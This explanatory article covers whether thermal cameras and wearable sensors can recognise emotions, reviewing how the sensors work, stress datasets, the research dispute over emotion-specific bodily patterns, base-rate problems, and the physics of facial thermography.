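# Can thermal cameras and body sensors recognise emotions? Measurement, data and the risks of use

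## What do these systems measure, and what do they claim to show?

Physiological emotion recognition is the use of bodily measurements to infer what a person feels. A thermal camera, a wristband or a cap of electrodes records a bodily change, such as a cooler nose, damper skin or a faster pulse, and a computer program turns the recording into a score or a word like "stressed". The approach belongs to affective computing, the branch of computer science that deals with emotion. Unlike the more familiar analysis of facial expressions in ordinary video, it mostly uses signals that depend on the autonomic nervous system, which regulates the heart, blood vessels, sweat glands and breathing without deliberate control. *From Stress to Affect* (Hagos and Aryal, 2026) lists mental health monitoring and stress management at work among the uses.

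The field takes its name from *Affective Computing*, a 1995 technical report in which Rosalind Picard of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology discussed computers that recognise and express emotion. Her laboratory soon tested the idea on bodily signals. For *Toward Machine Emotional Intelligence*, Picard, Vyzas and Healey recorded four signals from one person who tried to feel each of eight emotions daily for weeks. Their program picked the right emotion 81% of the time, compared with 12.5% for guessing. In a 2003 article that reused the title *Affective Computing*, Picard warned against reading this as 80% recognition of people's emotions, since the program only had to choose among eight options. Research on thermal images of the face dates from the late 1990s, but the use of AI in it grew slowly. *The Use of AI for Thermal Emotion Recognition* (Ordun, Raff and Purushotham, 2020) identified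 only eleven papers. In September 2022 Fitbit, a Google brand, released the first consumer wristband with continuous sweat sensing. Two years later, *What does electrodermal sensing reveal?* (McDuff and Thomson, 2024) drew on 10 million hours of data from almost 16,000 wearers.

### From an event to an output

*Introducing WESAD, a Multimodal Dataset for Wearable Stress and Affect Detection* (Schmidt, Reiss and colleagues, 2018) describes an experiment in which graduate students at a Bosch research centre took the Trier Social Stress Test, a standard laboratory method of provoking stress. Each student gave a five-minute speech on their own strengths and weaknesses to three people presented as human-resources specialists, then counted down from 2023 in steps of 17, starting again after every mistake.

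Under such pressure, the sympathetic branch of the autonomic nervous system, which prepares the body for exertion, becomes more active. The heart beats faster and the skin sweats more. At the wrist, the pulse changes how much light the skin absorbs, and a wristband takes 64 light readings a second. At this point it has stored only those readings, which form a wavy line when plotted.

Ademtew and Goytom (2025), in *Synheart Emotion*, describe the remaining steps for software that their company, Synheart AI, developed on recordings from this experiment. The program filters the line, finds the peak of each pulse and measures the time between peaks. It discards intervals shorter than 300 or longer than 2,000 milliseconds as errors. From each two-minute stretch it computes five features, which are summary numbers: the average interval, the average heart rate, and three measures of heart rate variability,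 the variation in timing from one beat to the next. One of these, the root mean square of successive differences (RMSSD), is

RMSSD = √[ Σ (RRᵢ₊₁ − RRᵢ)² / (n − 1) ]

where RRᵢ is the i-th interval and n the number of intervals. Take four intervals of 800, 850, 790 and 810 milliseconds. The successive differences are 50, −60 and 20, so the RMSSD is about 47 milliseconds, at an average heart rate of about 74 beats a minute. A classifier, a program that sorts inputs into classes, receives the five features and returns "Baseline", "Stress" or "Amusement" with a confidence score.

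Causes run down this chain from the panel of specialists to the light sensor, and the inference runs back up. At almost every link, several different causes could have produced the same result. This is true even between nerves and heart. Quigley, Gianaros and colleagues (2024), in *Publication guidelines for human heart rate and heart rate variability studies*, point out that the sympathetic branch and the parasympathetic branch, which slows the heart, can act independently, so different combinations of the two can produce the same change in heart rate.

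### What each sensor records

Thermal cameras record the infrared radiation that skin emits. Software corrects for heat from the surroundings, converts the radiation into a map of surface temperature, and then follows a region of interest, a patch of the face such as the nose tip or forehead, from frame to frame. *New Frontiers for Applications of Thermal Infrared Imaging Devices* (Cardone and Merla, 2017) describes how researchers have also measured the pulse from the skin over large blood vessels, breathing from the warm and cool air at the nostrils, and sweating from the cold dots that active glands leave on the face.

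Electrodermal activity (EDA) is the change in the skin's electrical conductance caused by sweat glands. The instrument passes a small current between two electrodes, usually on the fingers. *Cognitive state monitoring for neuroadaptive information visualization* describes the resulting signal as a slowly drifting level with faster rises on top. A rise typically comes one to five seconds after a stimulus, according to *Short-Term Detection of Dynamic Stress Levels in Exergaming with Wearables*.

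Photoplethysmography (PPG) measures the pulse optically, from the light that blood under the skin absorbs. Electrocardiography (ECG) records the heart's electrical activity through electrodes, and its sharper peaks allow more exact timing. Both give heart rate and heart rate variability, but Quigley and colleagues report that they typically agree less as the wearer becomes more active.

A skin temperature sensor, often built into a wristband, touches the body at one spot and measures the temperature there. In tests by Schmidt and colleagues, skin temperature alone was almost no help in detecting stress. Their best classifier using only temperature was right 69.5% of the time, while a program that always answered "not stressed" would have been right 69.9% of the time.

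Electroencephalography (EEG) records the brain's electrical activity from the scalp, usually through electrodes in a cap. Systems typically use the strength of the signal in several frequency bands as features. Unlike the other measures in this group, EEG does not rely on the autonomic nervous system.

### Describing and labelling an emotion

Researchers describe emotional states either with named categories, such as fear, anger and joy, or with positions on continuous scales. The usual scales are valence, how pleasant or unpleasant a feeling is, and arousal, how activated or calm a person is. Terror and elation can both be high in arousal while lying at opposite ends of the valence scale. When the Bosch students rated their own feelings, average arousal was 2.5 after the resting period and 6.8 after the stress test, while valence fell from 6.7 to 4.5. Funny videos raised valence to 7.5 but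 left arousal near its resting level, at 3.0.

Several of the common signals track arousal far better than valence. McDuff and Thomson found that the skin conductance of wearers in Kansas peaked during the field goal that won their team the 2023 Super Bowl. Across their sample, it was also higher on Thanksgiving than on an ordinary Thursday, though food and activity may partly explain this. The survey *Foundation of Affective Computing and Interaction* (2025) lists electrodermal activity and skin temperature mainly as signals of arousal, and the electrical activity of muscles as a signal of valence. Picard reported that her program distinguished emotions with similar arousal and different valence, but only in the one person whose data it had learned from.

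Developers train a classifier on many stretches of signal, each labelled with the emotion that the dataset records as present. An algorithm adjusts the classifier's internal rule until its answers match the labels as often as possible. The developers then count the matches on examples they held back, so accuracy in this field means agreement with the labels, including any that are wrong. A label may come from the participant's own report or from an observer. Schmidt and colleagues took theirs from the timetable of the experiment, so every moment of the stress test counted as stress, regardless of what the student felt.

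Labels based on a study's timetable can differ from what participants feel. *Differentiating Physical and Psychological Stress Using Wearable Physiological Signals and Salivary Cortisol* (Kaya, Athanassopoulou and colleagues, 2026) reports a small experiment at the University of Cambridge in which six adults took a version of the same stress test and had a resting session on another day. On a scale from 0 to 10, one participant gave the resting session a 6 and the stress test a 4, but the session this person found worse was still labelled "rest".

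The list of labels also limits the possible answers. A program with the classes baseline, stress and amusement will assign a frightened or grieving person to one of those three. Picard, borrowing from the psychologist Jerome Kagan, compares emotion with weather, where people have names for storms and blizzards but hardly any for the states in between, which make up most of the weather.

### Three claims behind one word

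An output such as "stressed" rests on three claims, and each needs its own evidence:

- The sensor measures the bodily change correctly.
- The change accompanies an emotion on average, over many people or occasions.
- The emotion of one person at one moment can be inferred from the change.

Researchers check whether a sensor measures correctly by comparing it with an established instrument. Thermal cameras have done well in such comparisons. Cardone and Merla cite work in which thermal measurements of sweating around the nose correlated at 0.94 or higher with ordinary EDA, and a method of measuring the pulse that had a mean accuracy of 95% on twelve people. These figures don't measure how well the cameras recognise emotion, and they depend on considerable control over the room and the person in it.

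Heart activity is harder to measure with optical sensors on a moving wrist. Heart rate variability normally falls under stress, but it rose in the wrist data that Ademtew and Goytom analysed. The median RMSSD, a measure of this variability, was 288 milliseconds at baseline and 397 under stress. Average heart rate barely differed between the conditions, yet Schmidt and colleagues, who used chest electrodes in the same experiment, found it to be one of the two most useful features. Ademtew and Goytom attribute the rise in variability to differences between people and to wrist movement. If movement explains much of it, their classifier may have learned partly to detect arm movement rather than stress.

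There is much less doubt that bodily changes accompany stress on average, at least when a strong stressor is compared with quiet rest. In the Cambridge experiment, average heart rate rose from 68 beats a minute at baseline to 97 in the stress test, and skin conductance also rose. Psychologists have long disputed the stronger claim that fear, anger and sadness each have their own bodily pattern.

The Cambridge system had trouble inferring whether an individual was psychologically stressed. Its participants also did a session of hard cycling, which raised their average heart rate to 176. Kaya and colleagues trained a classifier on the wearable signals of five people and tested it on the sixth, repeating this for each person. It recognised 83% of the ten-minute windows of physical stress but only half of the windows of psychological stress, and it classified the other half as rest. When the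 researchers added measurements of cortisol, a stress hormone, from saliva, it recognised 83% of the psychological stress windows. These percentages are rough because there were only six participants, but the difficulty does not come from the small sample. Many other things raise a pulse, so a person with a raised pulse may be unlikely to be stressed, even if stress usually raises the pulse. Sweating also has other causes, and *Wearable Sensing for Personal Thermal Comfort in the Built Environment* treats EDA as an early sign that a person is getting too warm.

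Research papers often go from a sensor reading to an emotion in one sentence. Hagos and Aryal call wearable signals "objective, real-time indicators of affective state". Skin conductance can be measured objectively, but the claim that it indicates an affective state needs proof. *Emotion Recognition from Physiological Signals Using Machine Learning Algorithms Under Controlled Emotional Stimuli* (2026) argues that body signals are more reliable for recognising emotion because people have less voluntary control over them, and Ordun and colleagues list among the advantages of thermal imaging that physiological responses "cannot be faked". Even if that is true, these responses don't necessarily indicate emotion, since people also sweat in a hot room.

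Manufacturers are franker than some researchers about what these systems measure. Google explains in *How we trained Fitbit's Body Response feature to detect stress* that it trained the feature on a mock job interview and a surprise maths test, and that a first date or a big party causes many of the same signals. The software switches the detector off during exercise and asks wearers to record how they felt. Google advertises that the Pixel Watch 4 detects "positive and negative stress, including excitement", which amounts to a claim to detect arousal. Garmin watches use heart rate variability to calculate a stress score from 0 to 100. *Assessing Stress Level Scores Against Wearables-Driven Physiological Measurements* (2025) compared that score with what people said they felt and found that it had only marginal predictive value and that heart rate alone was a better predictor.

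### Why high accuracy is not enough

Construct validity is evidence that a measurement reflects the thing it is named after. A high score on a dataset does not provide that evidence, and the Bosch experiment shows why.

Schmidt and colleagues distinguished stress from non-stress with 93% accuracy in people whose data were not used for training. Breathing alone gave 88%, the highest accuracy of any single chest signal. But the students talked during the stress test, whereas they read magazines or watched videos in the other conditions, and talking changes how a person breathes. The researchers acknowledge that their classifiers may partly have learned to tell speaking from silence. A program that had learned only this would still score well on this dataset, where speech and stress mostly coincide. In an office, it would report stress during a cheerful phone call and miss a colleague who was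 worrying in silence.

Speech may not account for the whole result. The wristband's physiological signals also reached 88% without any breathing sensor, while motion sensors alone reached at most 74%, so the classifiers were not simply detecting gross movement. But talking affects the heart as well as the breath. *Speech Detection via Respiratory Inductance Plethysmography, Thoracic Impedance, Accelerometers, and Gyroscopes* describes how talking can mask the fall in heart rate variability that stress causes. Separating the effects of speech and stress would require recordings of people who talk while calm and of people who are stressed but silent. A higher score on the same recordings would not be enough, because a better speech detector would also score higher.

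## Do different emotions leave different traces in the body?

A sensor can distinguish emotions only if each produces a bodily pattern that the others do not. Psychologists have argued about this property, called specificity, since the 1880s, when William James proposed that every emotion has its own bodily expression. Walter Cannon objected in 1927 that the autonomic nervous system responds in much the same way whatever the emotion.

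*Emotion Fingerprints or Emotion Populations?* (Siegel, Sands and colleagues, 2018) names the two modern positions. Under the fingerprint hypothesis, anger has a typical bodily pattern that fear and sadness lack. Self-control or poor measurement may blur the pattern in a particular case, but it remains recognisable. Under the population hypothesis, "anger" covers many different episodes that share no core bodily pattern. An angry person may shout, cry, freeze or laugh. Each makes different demands on the heart and lungs, so the state of the body depends on what the person is doing or about to do.

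A detector trained in a laboratory should still work in an office if each emotion has its own bodily fingerprint. If the population hypothesis is right, the detector also needs information about who the person is and what is happening.

### The case for distinct patterns

Those who argue that emotions have distinct bodily patterns still cite a 1983 experiment by Paul Ekman, Robert Levenson and Wallace Friesen, published in *Science*. Sixteen people, twelve of them actors, either moved their facial muscles one by one into the expression of an emotion or relived a time when they had felt it. Heart rate rose more with anger and fear than with happiness, and the fingers warmed more with anger than with fear. The three researchers later reported similar differences in people who were not actors. However, some of these expressions are harder to make than others, and effort alone can raise heart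 rate.

In 2010 Sylvia Kreibig reviewed 134 studies of emotion and the autonomic nervous system. *Towards PPG-based anger detection for emotion regulation* summarises her results for anger. In most studies, heart rate rose, heart rate variability fell, and both resistance in the blood vessels and blood pressure between beats increased. This is decent evidence that anger usually shifts these measures in the same direction, but weaker evidence that the pattern is unique to anger, since "most studies" allows for many exceptions and stress also raises heart rate and lowers its variability.

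Kragel and LaBar tested whether a combination of bodily signals can distinguish emotions. In *Multivariate pattern classification reveals autonomic and experiential representations of discrete emotions* (2013), they recorded sweat, heart, breathing and stomach activity while people watched films and listened to music chosen to provoke six emotions. A classifier that used all the bodily signals was right 58% of the time, far above chance, while one that used people's own ratings of how they felt was right 88% of the time.

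Most of this research compares a signal's average level during a film with its average beforehand. Pasquini, Noohi and colleagues (2022), in *Dynamic autonomic nervous system states arise during emotions*, argue that emotions last only seconds and that such averages hide them. They recorded eight channels, including breathing, pulse, sweat and finger temperature, from 45 healthy adults with an average age of 74. Each person watched five clips of about 90 seconds, one each for awe, sadness, amusement, disgust and nurturant love. An algorithm then grouped seconds with similar readings, without using any information about which clip was playing. This produced five bodily states, each most common during a different clip.

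In data averaged over all 45 people, the states matched the clips closely. One state filled the whole awe clip and another filled 92% of the sadness clip. The match was much looser in individuals, who spent on average 43% of the awe clip in the "awe" state but only 24% of the love clip in the "love" state. An even spread over the five states would give 20% for each. The individual figures are the relevant ones for a wristband, because it measures only one person.

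Each emotion also had only one clip, and everyone saw the clips in the same order. The "awe" state may therefore reflect the particular nature documentary, or its place in the sequence, rather than awe. People who spent longer in a clip's typical state did not report feeling the emotion more strongly, although the three-point rating scale may have been too coarse to show a link. Pasquini and colleagues think it unlikely that they have found the single fingerprint of any emotion, and regard each state as one possible form the emotion can take.

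The strongest recent evidence that different emotions leave different traces comes from cameras. *Beyond Valence and Arousal* (Simhon, Meiran and colleagues, 2025) analysed recordings of 110 Israeli students who watched short clips intended to provoke disgust, fear, amusement, sexual desire or no emotion. An ordinary colour camera, a near-infrared camera and a thermal camera filmed each face. A classifier trained on 109 students and tested on the remaining one chose the right category 44% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

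A classifier could do better than chance without detecting any particular emotion. If it detected only that a student was aroused and displeased, it could still rule out amusement. Simhon and colleagues therefore checked how well the students' ratings of valence (pleasantness) and arousal accounted for the classifier's output. These ratings explained about 14% of the variation in that output from clip to clip, while the emotions the students named explained 42%. The students' faces apparently differed between emotions in ways that pleasantness and arousal did not account for.

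The classifier picked up some differences that people could not see. Ten members of the laboratory watched a sample of the face recordings and recognised fear 19% of the time and sexual desire 17% of the time, no better than chance. The classifier reached 40% for fear and 60% for sexual desire. For amusement and disgust, the human judges did about as well as the classifier, probably because both could use visible expressions.

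This is good evidence against the view that a face reveals only valence and arousal. It is less useful for judging thermal cameras or wristbands, because the classifier combined all three cameras and may have relied partly on ordinary smiles and grimaces. Each test used students the classifier had not seen before, but it had been trained on 109 other people's reactions to the same clips. It may therefore have learned features of those clips, such as the moment when viewers flinch.

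### The case against

Siegel and colleagues pooled 202 laboratory studies of healthy adults. Emotions clearly affected the body. Across the emotion categories, the average effect was an increase for 59% of the autonomic measures. But the pattern of effects did not clearly separate one emotion from another.

Studies of the same emotion also disagreed with each other. For over half of the effects, at least 30% of the variation between studies was beyond what chance differences between samples would produce (this share, called I², is the usual measure of such disagreement). The method of provoking the emotion, such as films or imagination, explained little of this disagreement. Correcting for the tendency of journals to publish positive results shrank the average effects further.

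Pooled studies differ in their equipment, participants and procedures, any of which could hide a real pattern. In *Fear-Related Psychophysiological Patterns Are Situation and Individual Dependent*, McVeigh, Kleckner and colleagues (2024) avoided most of these differences by studying one emotion in one laboratory. Their participants were students at Northeastern University in Boston, 95 with usable sweat data and 93 with usable heart data. Each student watched 36 first-person videos of about 20 seconds, 12 each of heights, spiders and social situations. Each group ranged from mild to frightening; the heights videos, for example, ranged from walking down stairs to walking along the edge of a cliff. The students rated their fear after every video.

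The researchers then tried to predict the fear rating from the body, as an emotion detector would:

fear = β × signal + b

Here the signal is either the rate of sweat responses or the average time between heartbeats, and b is a constant. The slope β is the change in fear that goes with a one-unit change in the signal, with all quantities measured in standard deviations. If fear has a fingerprint, β should be roughly the same for everyone in every situation.

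The link between fear and sweat responses differed across the three situations. The slope was between 0.35 and 0.47 for heights, a fairly strong link. It was between 0.03 and 0.15 for spiders, and between −0.03 and 0.11 for social situations, which is compatible with no link. The heart results contradicted the popular idea that fear makes the heart beat faster. Students who felt more afraid during the videos of heights and social situations had slower heartbeats, and for spiders there was no clear relation. McVeigh and colleagues mention studies of people walking through a haunted house in which heart rate rose with fear. Sitting still watching a video of heights and walking through a haunted house may both be frightening, but they prepare the body for different actions.

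McVeigh and colleagues compared seven versions of the equation. The best one had a separate slope for each situation and let individuals vary around it. For sweat, it outperformed the single-slope version by more than ten standard errors, and the single-slope version outperformed a model with no link between body and fear by about six standard errors. This helps to explain why the dispute has lasted so long. A researcher who tests only whether sweating and fear are related will find that they are, and may never learn how much the relation depends on the situation.

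A programming error put a longer pause before the heights videos than before the others, so the researchers ran extra analyses to check that this had not produced the result. *Subjective and psychophysiological response to pictures of ancestral and modern threats*, a separate experiment with photographs, also found that the link between reported fear and bodily reaction varies with the type of threat. People who reported more fear were more likely to show a bodily reaction to pictures of heights, firearms and airborne disease. There was no such relation for venomous snakes, even though people rated them the most frightening. Fear ratings and type of threat together explained only about 7% of the variation in bodily reactions.

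In response to negative laboratory results, Levenson argues that pictures and film clips may be too weak to set off the full pattern, which would appear when people face real danger or loss. Siegel and colleagues object that the fingerprint hypothesis becomes very hard to disprove if its defenders can attribute every negative result to weak stimuli or noise. Both sides can agree that researchers should also study emotions outside the laboratory.

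*Context-aware experience sampling reveals the scale of variation in affective experience* (Hoemann, Khan and colleagues, 2020) followed 52 people who wore heart sensors for about fourteen days, eight hours a day. When the time between heartbeats changed sharply although the wearer had not moved, the wearer received a phone prompt to report how pleasant and how activated they felt and to describe the emotion in their own words. The analysis covered the 46 people with enough clean recordings. An algorithm sorted each person's moments separately into groups with similar changes in six measures of heart activity.

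It found 219 groups, between three and eight per person. Each emotion word was spread over two groups on average, and every group contained many words. One participant, for example, used "tired", "calm", "uncomfortable" and "bored" for a substantial number of moments in all four of their groups. Under the fingerprint hypothesis, one group might instead have held a person's angry moments and another their happy ones.

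These results are evidence against a simple code that links heart activity to emotion words. They are weaker evidence against Levenson's view, because two weeks of ordinary life include a lot of tiredness and boredom and probably little terror. The analysis also used only heart data, so it could not detect a pattern that depends on sweat or breathing. The studies by Siegel, McVeigh and Hoemann are not fully independent, because Karen Quigley, a psychologist at Northeastern University, co-wrote all three.

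### Classification with and without labels

Quigley also co-wrote *Comparing supervised and unsupervised approaches to emotion categorization in the human brain* (Azari, Westlin and colleagues, 2020), the most direct attempt to explain how classifiers can succeed if fingerprints don't exist. The paper analysed the same data with supervised and unsupervised learning. Supervised learning, the usual method, trains a program on labelled examples. In unsupervised learning, the program receives only the measurements, groups similar ones and estimates how many groups there are. If the labels correspond to the main natural divisions in the data, both methods should arrive at similar categories.

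The researchers used brain scans of people imagining emotional scenes, heart recordings from a study by Hoemann and colleagues, and viewers' ratings of video clips on 14 scales such as pleasantness and safety.

| Data | Supervised accuracy | Chance | Groups found without labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brain scans of 16 people, three emotions | 46% | 33% | One to three per person |
| Heart activity of 46 people, each person's three commonest emotion words | 47% | Lower, judged by shuffling the labels | Three to eight per person |
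| Ratings of 908 video clips, nine emotions | 47% | 11% | Three in total |

The supervised programs beat chance every time. The unsupervised programs also found groups, but these mixed the emotions. For half of the people in the brain scanner, the best solution was a single group. The difference was clearest in three people from the heart study. The supervised program chose the right word for them between 74% and 82% of the time, but the unsupervised program's groups mixed their words.

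Azari and colleagues tested whether the unsupervised method was too weak to find categories in the brain scans. They created artificial data with three known categories and added noise. The method recovered the categories better than chance even when the noise was far heavier than in real scans. This makes a weak method a less likely explanation for the brain scan results, but they did not run the check on the heart data.

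The researchers leave two explanations open. Emotions may produce distinct signals in the body, but ones so faint that they are obscured by larger differences, such as those caused by the time of day or what a person had for breakfast. Alternatively, everyday emotion words may not correspond to natural divisions in the body, and the supervised programs may succeed by using something else that the labelled examples share.

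Pasquini and colleagues also used an unsupervised method, but theirs recovered the intended emotions. The study designs probably explain much of the difference. Pasquini's participants all saw the same five clips, which makes similar bodily patterns easier to find, whereas people in the heart study labelled whatever happened to them over two weeks.

Developers can reasonably aim for correct predictions without finding natural groups. But a rule that depends on the choice of clips or on one person's habits will fail when those change, and above-chance accuracy on the original data doesn't rule this out.

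Above-chance accuracy is also easier to achieve than it sounds. Suppose that heart rate rises by an average of 8 beats a minute in anger and 4 in sadness, with a standard deviation of 10 around both averages. A rule that answers "anger" whenever the rise exceeds 6 will be right about 58% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss. Over a thousand episodes, that advantage would be too large to attribute to luck. Yet 42% of angry episodes would still fall closer to the average for sadness. The rule depends only on which average an episode is closer to, so it can beat chance even if few episodes resemble either average. Siegel and colleagues compare such averages to the typical American middle-class family, which had 3.13 members in 2014, although no actual family did.

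The defenders reasonably answer this example by saying that nobody should rely on one signal. If sixteen signals each separated anger from sadness as weakly as heart rate does here, and varied independently, a rule that combined them would be right about 79% of the time. This is because the distance between the averages for the two emotions, measured in standard deviations, grows with the square root of the number of signals, here from 0.4 to 1.6. Kragel and LaBar's success with combined signals fits this argument.

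A real system gains more from combining signals when they are independent. Sixteen copies of one signal would leave the accuracy at 58%, and heart rate, heart rate variability and the strength of the pulse in the finger all partly reflect the same nerves. The combined pattern for each emotion must also be the same from one study to the next. Siegel and colleagues report that it differed in the most informative case, in which Kragel and LaBar used the same films, music and methods as an earlier experiment by Stephens, Christie and Friedman (2010). Both teams could tell the emotions apart within their own data, but they did so using different patterns.

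### From "fear raises sweating" to "sweating means fear"

Even if fear always made people sweat, a detector could not reliably recognise fear from sweat alone, because other things cause sweating too. An experimenter who frightens people and measures their sweat learns how often fear produces sweating, but the user of a detector needs to know how often sweating comes from fear. Inferring the second from the first is called reverse inference.

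Hiding an emotion can also change the body's signals, as exercise and heat do. *Psychophysiological Effects of Downregulating Negative Emotions* (Zaehringer, Jennen-Steinmetz and colleagues, 2020) cites experiments in which people who hid their reaction to something unpleasant had higher sympathetic activity than people who reacted freely, though both groups reported the same feelings. The paper's own analysis of 78 studies found that hiding or rethinking an emotion has small bodily effects on average, but that these effects vary greatly between studies, so a detector could not easily correct for them.

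The body at rest can resemble the body during an emotion. Pasquini and colleagues had participants sit and look at a black X for two minutes before the clips began. For about 28% of that time, their bodies were in a state resembling one of the five seen during the clips.

Bayes' rule shows how much the other causes matter:

P(fear | signal) = P(signal | fear) × P(fear) / P(signal)

The left side is the probability that a person is afraid, given that the signal has appeared. On the right, P(signal | fear) is how often fear produces the signal, P(fear) is how common fear is, and P(signal) is how often the signal appears for any reason.

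A hypothetical wristband gives a signal whenever skin conductance rises above a set level. Its wearers work in a warm building with many stairs. The table divides 1,000 moments of their day by what is happening, with only one cause at a time for simplicity.

| What is happening | Moments | Share with a signal | Signals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fear | 20 | 80% | 16 |
| Exercise | 100 | 90% | 90 |
| Heat | 130 | 60% | 78 |
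| Mental effort | 250 | 40% | 100 |
| None of these | 500 | 5% | 25 |
| Total | 1,000 | | 309 |

The wristband signals 80% of the time when a wearer is afraid, but only 16 of the 309 signals come from fear. A signal therefore raises the probability that the wearer is afraid from 2% to 16/309, or about 5%. A manager who took each signal as a sign of fear would be wrong about 19 times out of 20.

The same wristband would do very well in a typical experiment. Suppose participants spend 500 moments watching frightening films and 500 resting in a cool room. The wristband would give 400 signals during fear and 25 during rest, so 94% of its signals would be correct. The device and the body's response to fear are unchanged, but participants aren't climbing stairs, working or getting hot, and fear is 25 times as common.

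Extra sensors solve only part of the problem. If a motion sensor were used to exclude every moment of exercise from the wristband's data, the share of signals caused by fear would rise from 5% to 7%. If a thermometer were used to exclude hot moments as well, the share would reach 11%. Signals caused by mental effort would remain, and no simple sensor can filter them out. Thermal cameras have the same problem when a nose cools for reasons other than emotion.

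The calculation also assumes that fear produces the signal equally often in every situation, but the results of McVeigh and colleagues make this doubtful. If a certain kind of fear, perhaps of a hostile colleague, did not change sweating, the signal would be no more common with that fear than without it, and the probability would stay at 2% whatever the wristband showed.

If a combination of signals appeared in 80% of fearful moments and in only 1% of all others, it would produce 16 correct alarms and about 10 false ones, so 62% of alarms would be correct. To show that such a specific pattern exists, researchers would have to test it against exercise, heat and effort as well as other emotions. Kragel and LaBar, Pasquini and colleagues, and Simhon and colleagues compared emotions with one another or with rest, in people sitting still.

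## What can the temperature of a face tell about a feeling?

A feeling can only affect a thermal image indirectly. It must change the activity of the autonomic nervous system, which must then alter blood flow or sweating, and that must warm or cool the skin enough for a camera to detect. Physiologists understand the last step well. But the body also uses these blood vessels and sweat glands to regulate its temperature, so a draught or a cup of coffee can have the same effect as a fright.

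### How a feeling could warm or cool the skin

Blood from the core of the body heats the skin. The skin cools when sympathetic nerves tighten the small vessels beneath it, because less warm blood arrives, and it warms when the vessels widen. The effect is clearest at the tip of the nose. *Facial thermal variations* (Kosonogov, De Zorzi and colleagues, 2017) explains that the nose tip has many direct links between small arteries and veins, which help to regulate body temperature, and no muscle underneath to add heat. Its vessels respond mainly to the sympathetic nerves, which cool it. Parasympathetic activity warms it, according to *Autonomic Responses to Emotional Stimuli in Children Affected by Facial Palsy* (2019).

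Sweat cools the skin as it evaporates. Cardone and Merla describe work by Pavlidis and colleagues, who used sweating around the nose as a measure of stress in surgical training and then in 59 drivers in a simulator. Breathing also changes the temperature around the nostrils, so measurements from a region of interest placed too low on the nose will partly reflect breathing.

Muscles also affect facial temperature, because they need more blood when they work. Jaramillo-Quintanar, Cruz-Albarran and colleagues (2022) note in *Face Thermal Map of the Mexican Population in the Basal State* that this warms the forehead, brow and chin.

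Some of these effects oppose each other. A frown warms the brow while sweat cools it, and the camera records only the net result. This may be one reason studies disagree about the forehead and the skin around the eyes. *Ear Thermography as a Candidate Dynamic Index of Sympathetic and Parasympathetic Activity* (2026) suggests they also disagree because neither branch of the autonomic nervous system clearly controls those regions.

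### A small change against a large background

Everything warmer than absolute zero emits radiation. The Stefan–Boltzmann law gives the amount:

W = εσT⁴

W is the power that each square metre of surface emits. The emissivity ε is the ratio of W to the power a perfect emitter would emit at the same temperature, and is about 0.98 for skin. σ is a constant, 5.67 × 10⁻⁸ watts per square metre per kelvin to the fourth power. T is the surface temperature in kelvin, which is the Celsius temperature plus 273.15.

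Skin at 34 °C, or 307.15 kelvin, emits about 494.6 watts per square metre. If it cools by 0.3 °C, it emits about 492.6 watts per square metre, a fall of 0.4%. Radiation depends on the fourth power of absolute temperature, so for small changes its percentage change is about four times that of the temperature, and 4 × 0.3 / 307.15 is 0.4%. A real camera detects only part of the infrared spectrum, so the percentage change it measures will differ a little.

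Good cameras can register a change this small. In *Automated Affective Computing Based on Bio-Signals Analysis and Deep Learning Approach*, Filippini, Di Crosta and colleagues (2022) used a camera with a sensitivity better than 0.03 °C, a tenth of the change in the example. Cheaper devices have a smaller margin. Cardone and Merla list a camera for mobile phones with a sensitivity of 0.15 °C, half of that change.

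A thermal camera's sensitivity is the smallest temperature difference it can register. Its absolute error, or how far a reading may be from the true temperature, is usually much larger. The camera in *An Empirical Study on the Impact of Different Interaction Methods* (2025) has a stated accuracy of ±0.3 °C, so if it reads 34.0 °C, the true temperature could be anywhere from 33.7 to 34.3 °C.

Part of this error arises because the camera also receives radiation that did not come from the skin. Cardone and Merla give the total as

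W_total = ετW_skin + (1 − ε)τW_room + (1 − τ)W_air

where τ is the share of radiation that passes through the air between face and camera, and the three W terms on the right are what perfect emitters would give off at the temperatures of the skin, the room and the air. The first term is the skin's own radiation, the second is radiation from the room that the skin reflects, and the third comes from the air. The software has to know or assume everything except the skin temperature before it can calculate that temperature.

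A wrong assumption about emissivity can cause an error almost as large as the emotional responses that researchers look for. *Dynamic Infrared Thermographic Evaluation of Facial Thermal Response During Face Mask Wearing* (2026) gives an emissivity range of 0.96 to 0.99 for human skin. Suppose that a person's skin has an emissivity of 0.96 but the software assumes 0.98. If the room is at 23 °C and the air has no effect, skin at 34.0 °C will give a reading of about 33.8 °C.

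The error matters little within one recording, because the reading will be about 0.2 °C too low both before and after a fright, and the difference will be nearly correct. The error does not cancel between recordings from two cameras, or from two days with the equipment set up differently. Even within a recording, it cancels only if the camera is stable. Filippini and colleagues calibrated their camera against a blackbody, a reference object that emits thermal radiation almost perfectly, to remove drift in the sensor.

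Even with a perfect camera, resting face temperatures would differ widely between people. Jaramillo-Quintanar and colleagues measured the resting faces of 152 people, including 57 cancer survivors, after at least 12 hours without food and in a room kept at about 20 °C. The forehead averaged 33.8 °C, with a standard deviation of 0.8 °C. The nose, which is the part of the face that responds most to emotion, averaged 30.8 °C and varied the most of the eight regions measured, with a standard deviation of 2.4 °C.

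Suppose that strong emotion cools the nose by 0.25 °C and that, as a simplification, resting temperatures follow a bell curve with the spread found in Mexico. A rule that sorts strangers into "calm" and "emotional" from a single nose reading would then be right about 52% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss.

Differences between cameras add to the problem. Ordun and colleagues compare thermal experiments that used resolutions from 160 × 120 to 640 × 480 pixels. At the lowest resolutions, the tip of a nose covers very few pixels. They list the margin of error between sensors as an open research question, with no known way to reduce it.

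Storing temperatures as shades of grey can also lose information. *Emotion Recognition Using Temporal Facial Skin Temperature and Eye-Opening Degree* (2025), a study of older adults in Japan, maps 29 to 37 °C onto brightness values from 0 to 255, so each step is about 0.03 °C. If the same 256 values covered 0 to 50 °C, each step would be about 0.2 °C, and rounding could hide most of the temperature change in an emotional response.

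### Does arousal cool the nose or warm it?

Kosonogov and colleagues showed sets of ten photographs to 24 students in Lille. Each set was pleasant, neutral or unpleasant and lasted 40 seconds, followed by three minutes of rest. The nose tip cooled more with emotional photographs than with neutral ones, and pleasant and unpleasant photographs had about the same effect. Students who found the emotional photographs much more arousing than the neutral ones tended to show a larger difference in cooling, with a correlation magnitude of 0.60. On this evidence, nose-tip temperature reflects arousal but not valence, so a camera measuring it could not distinguish delight from disgust.

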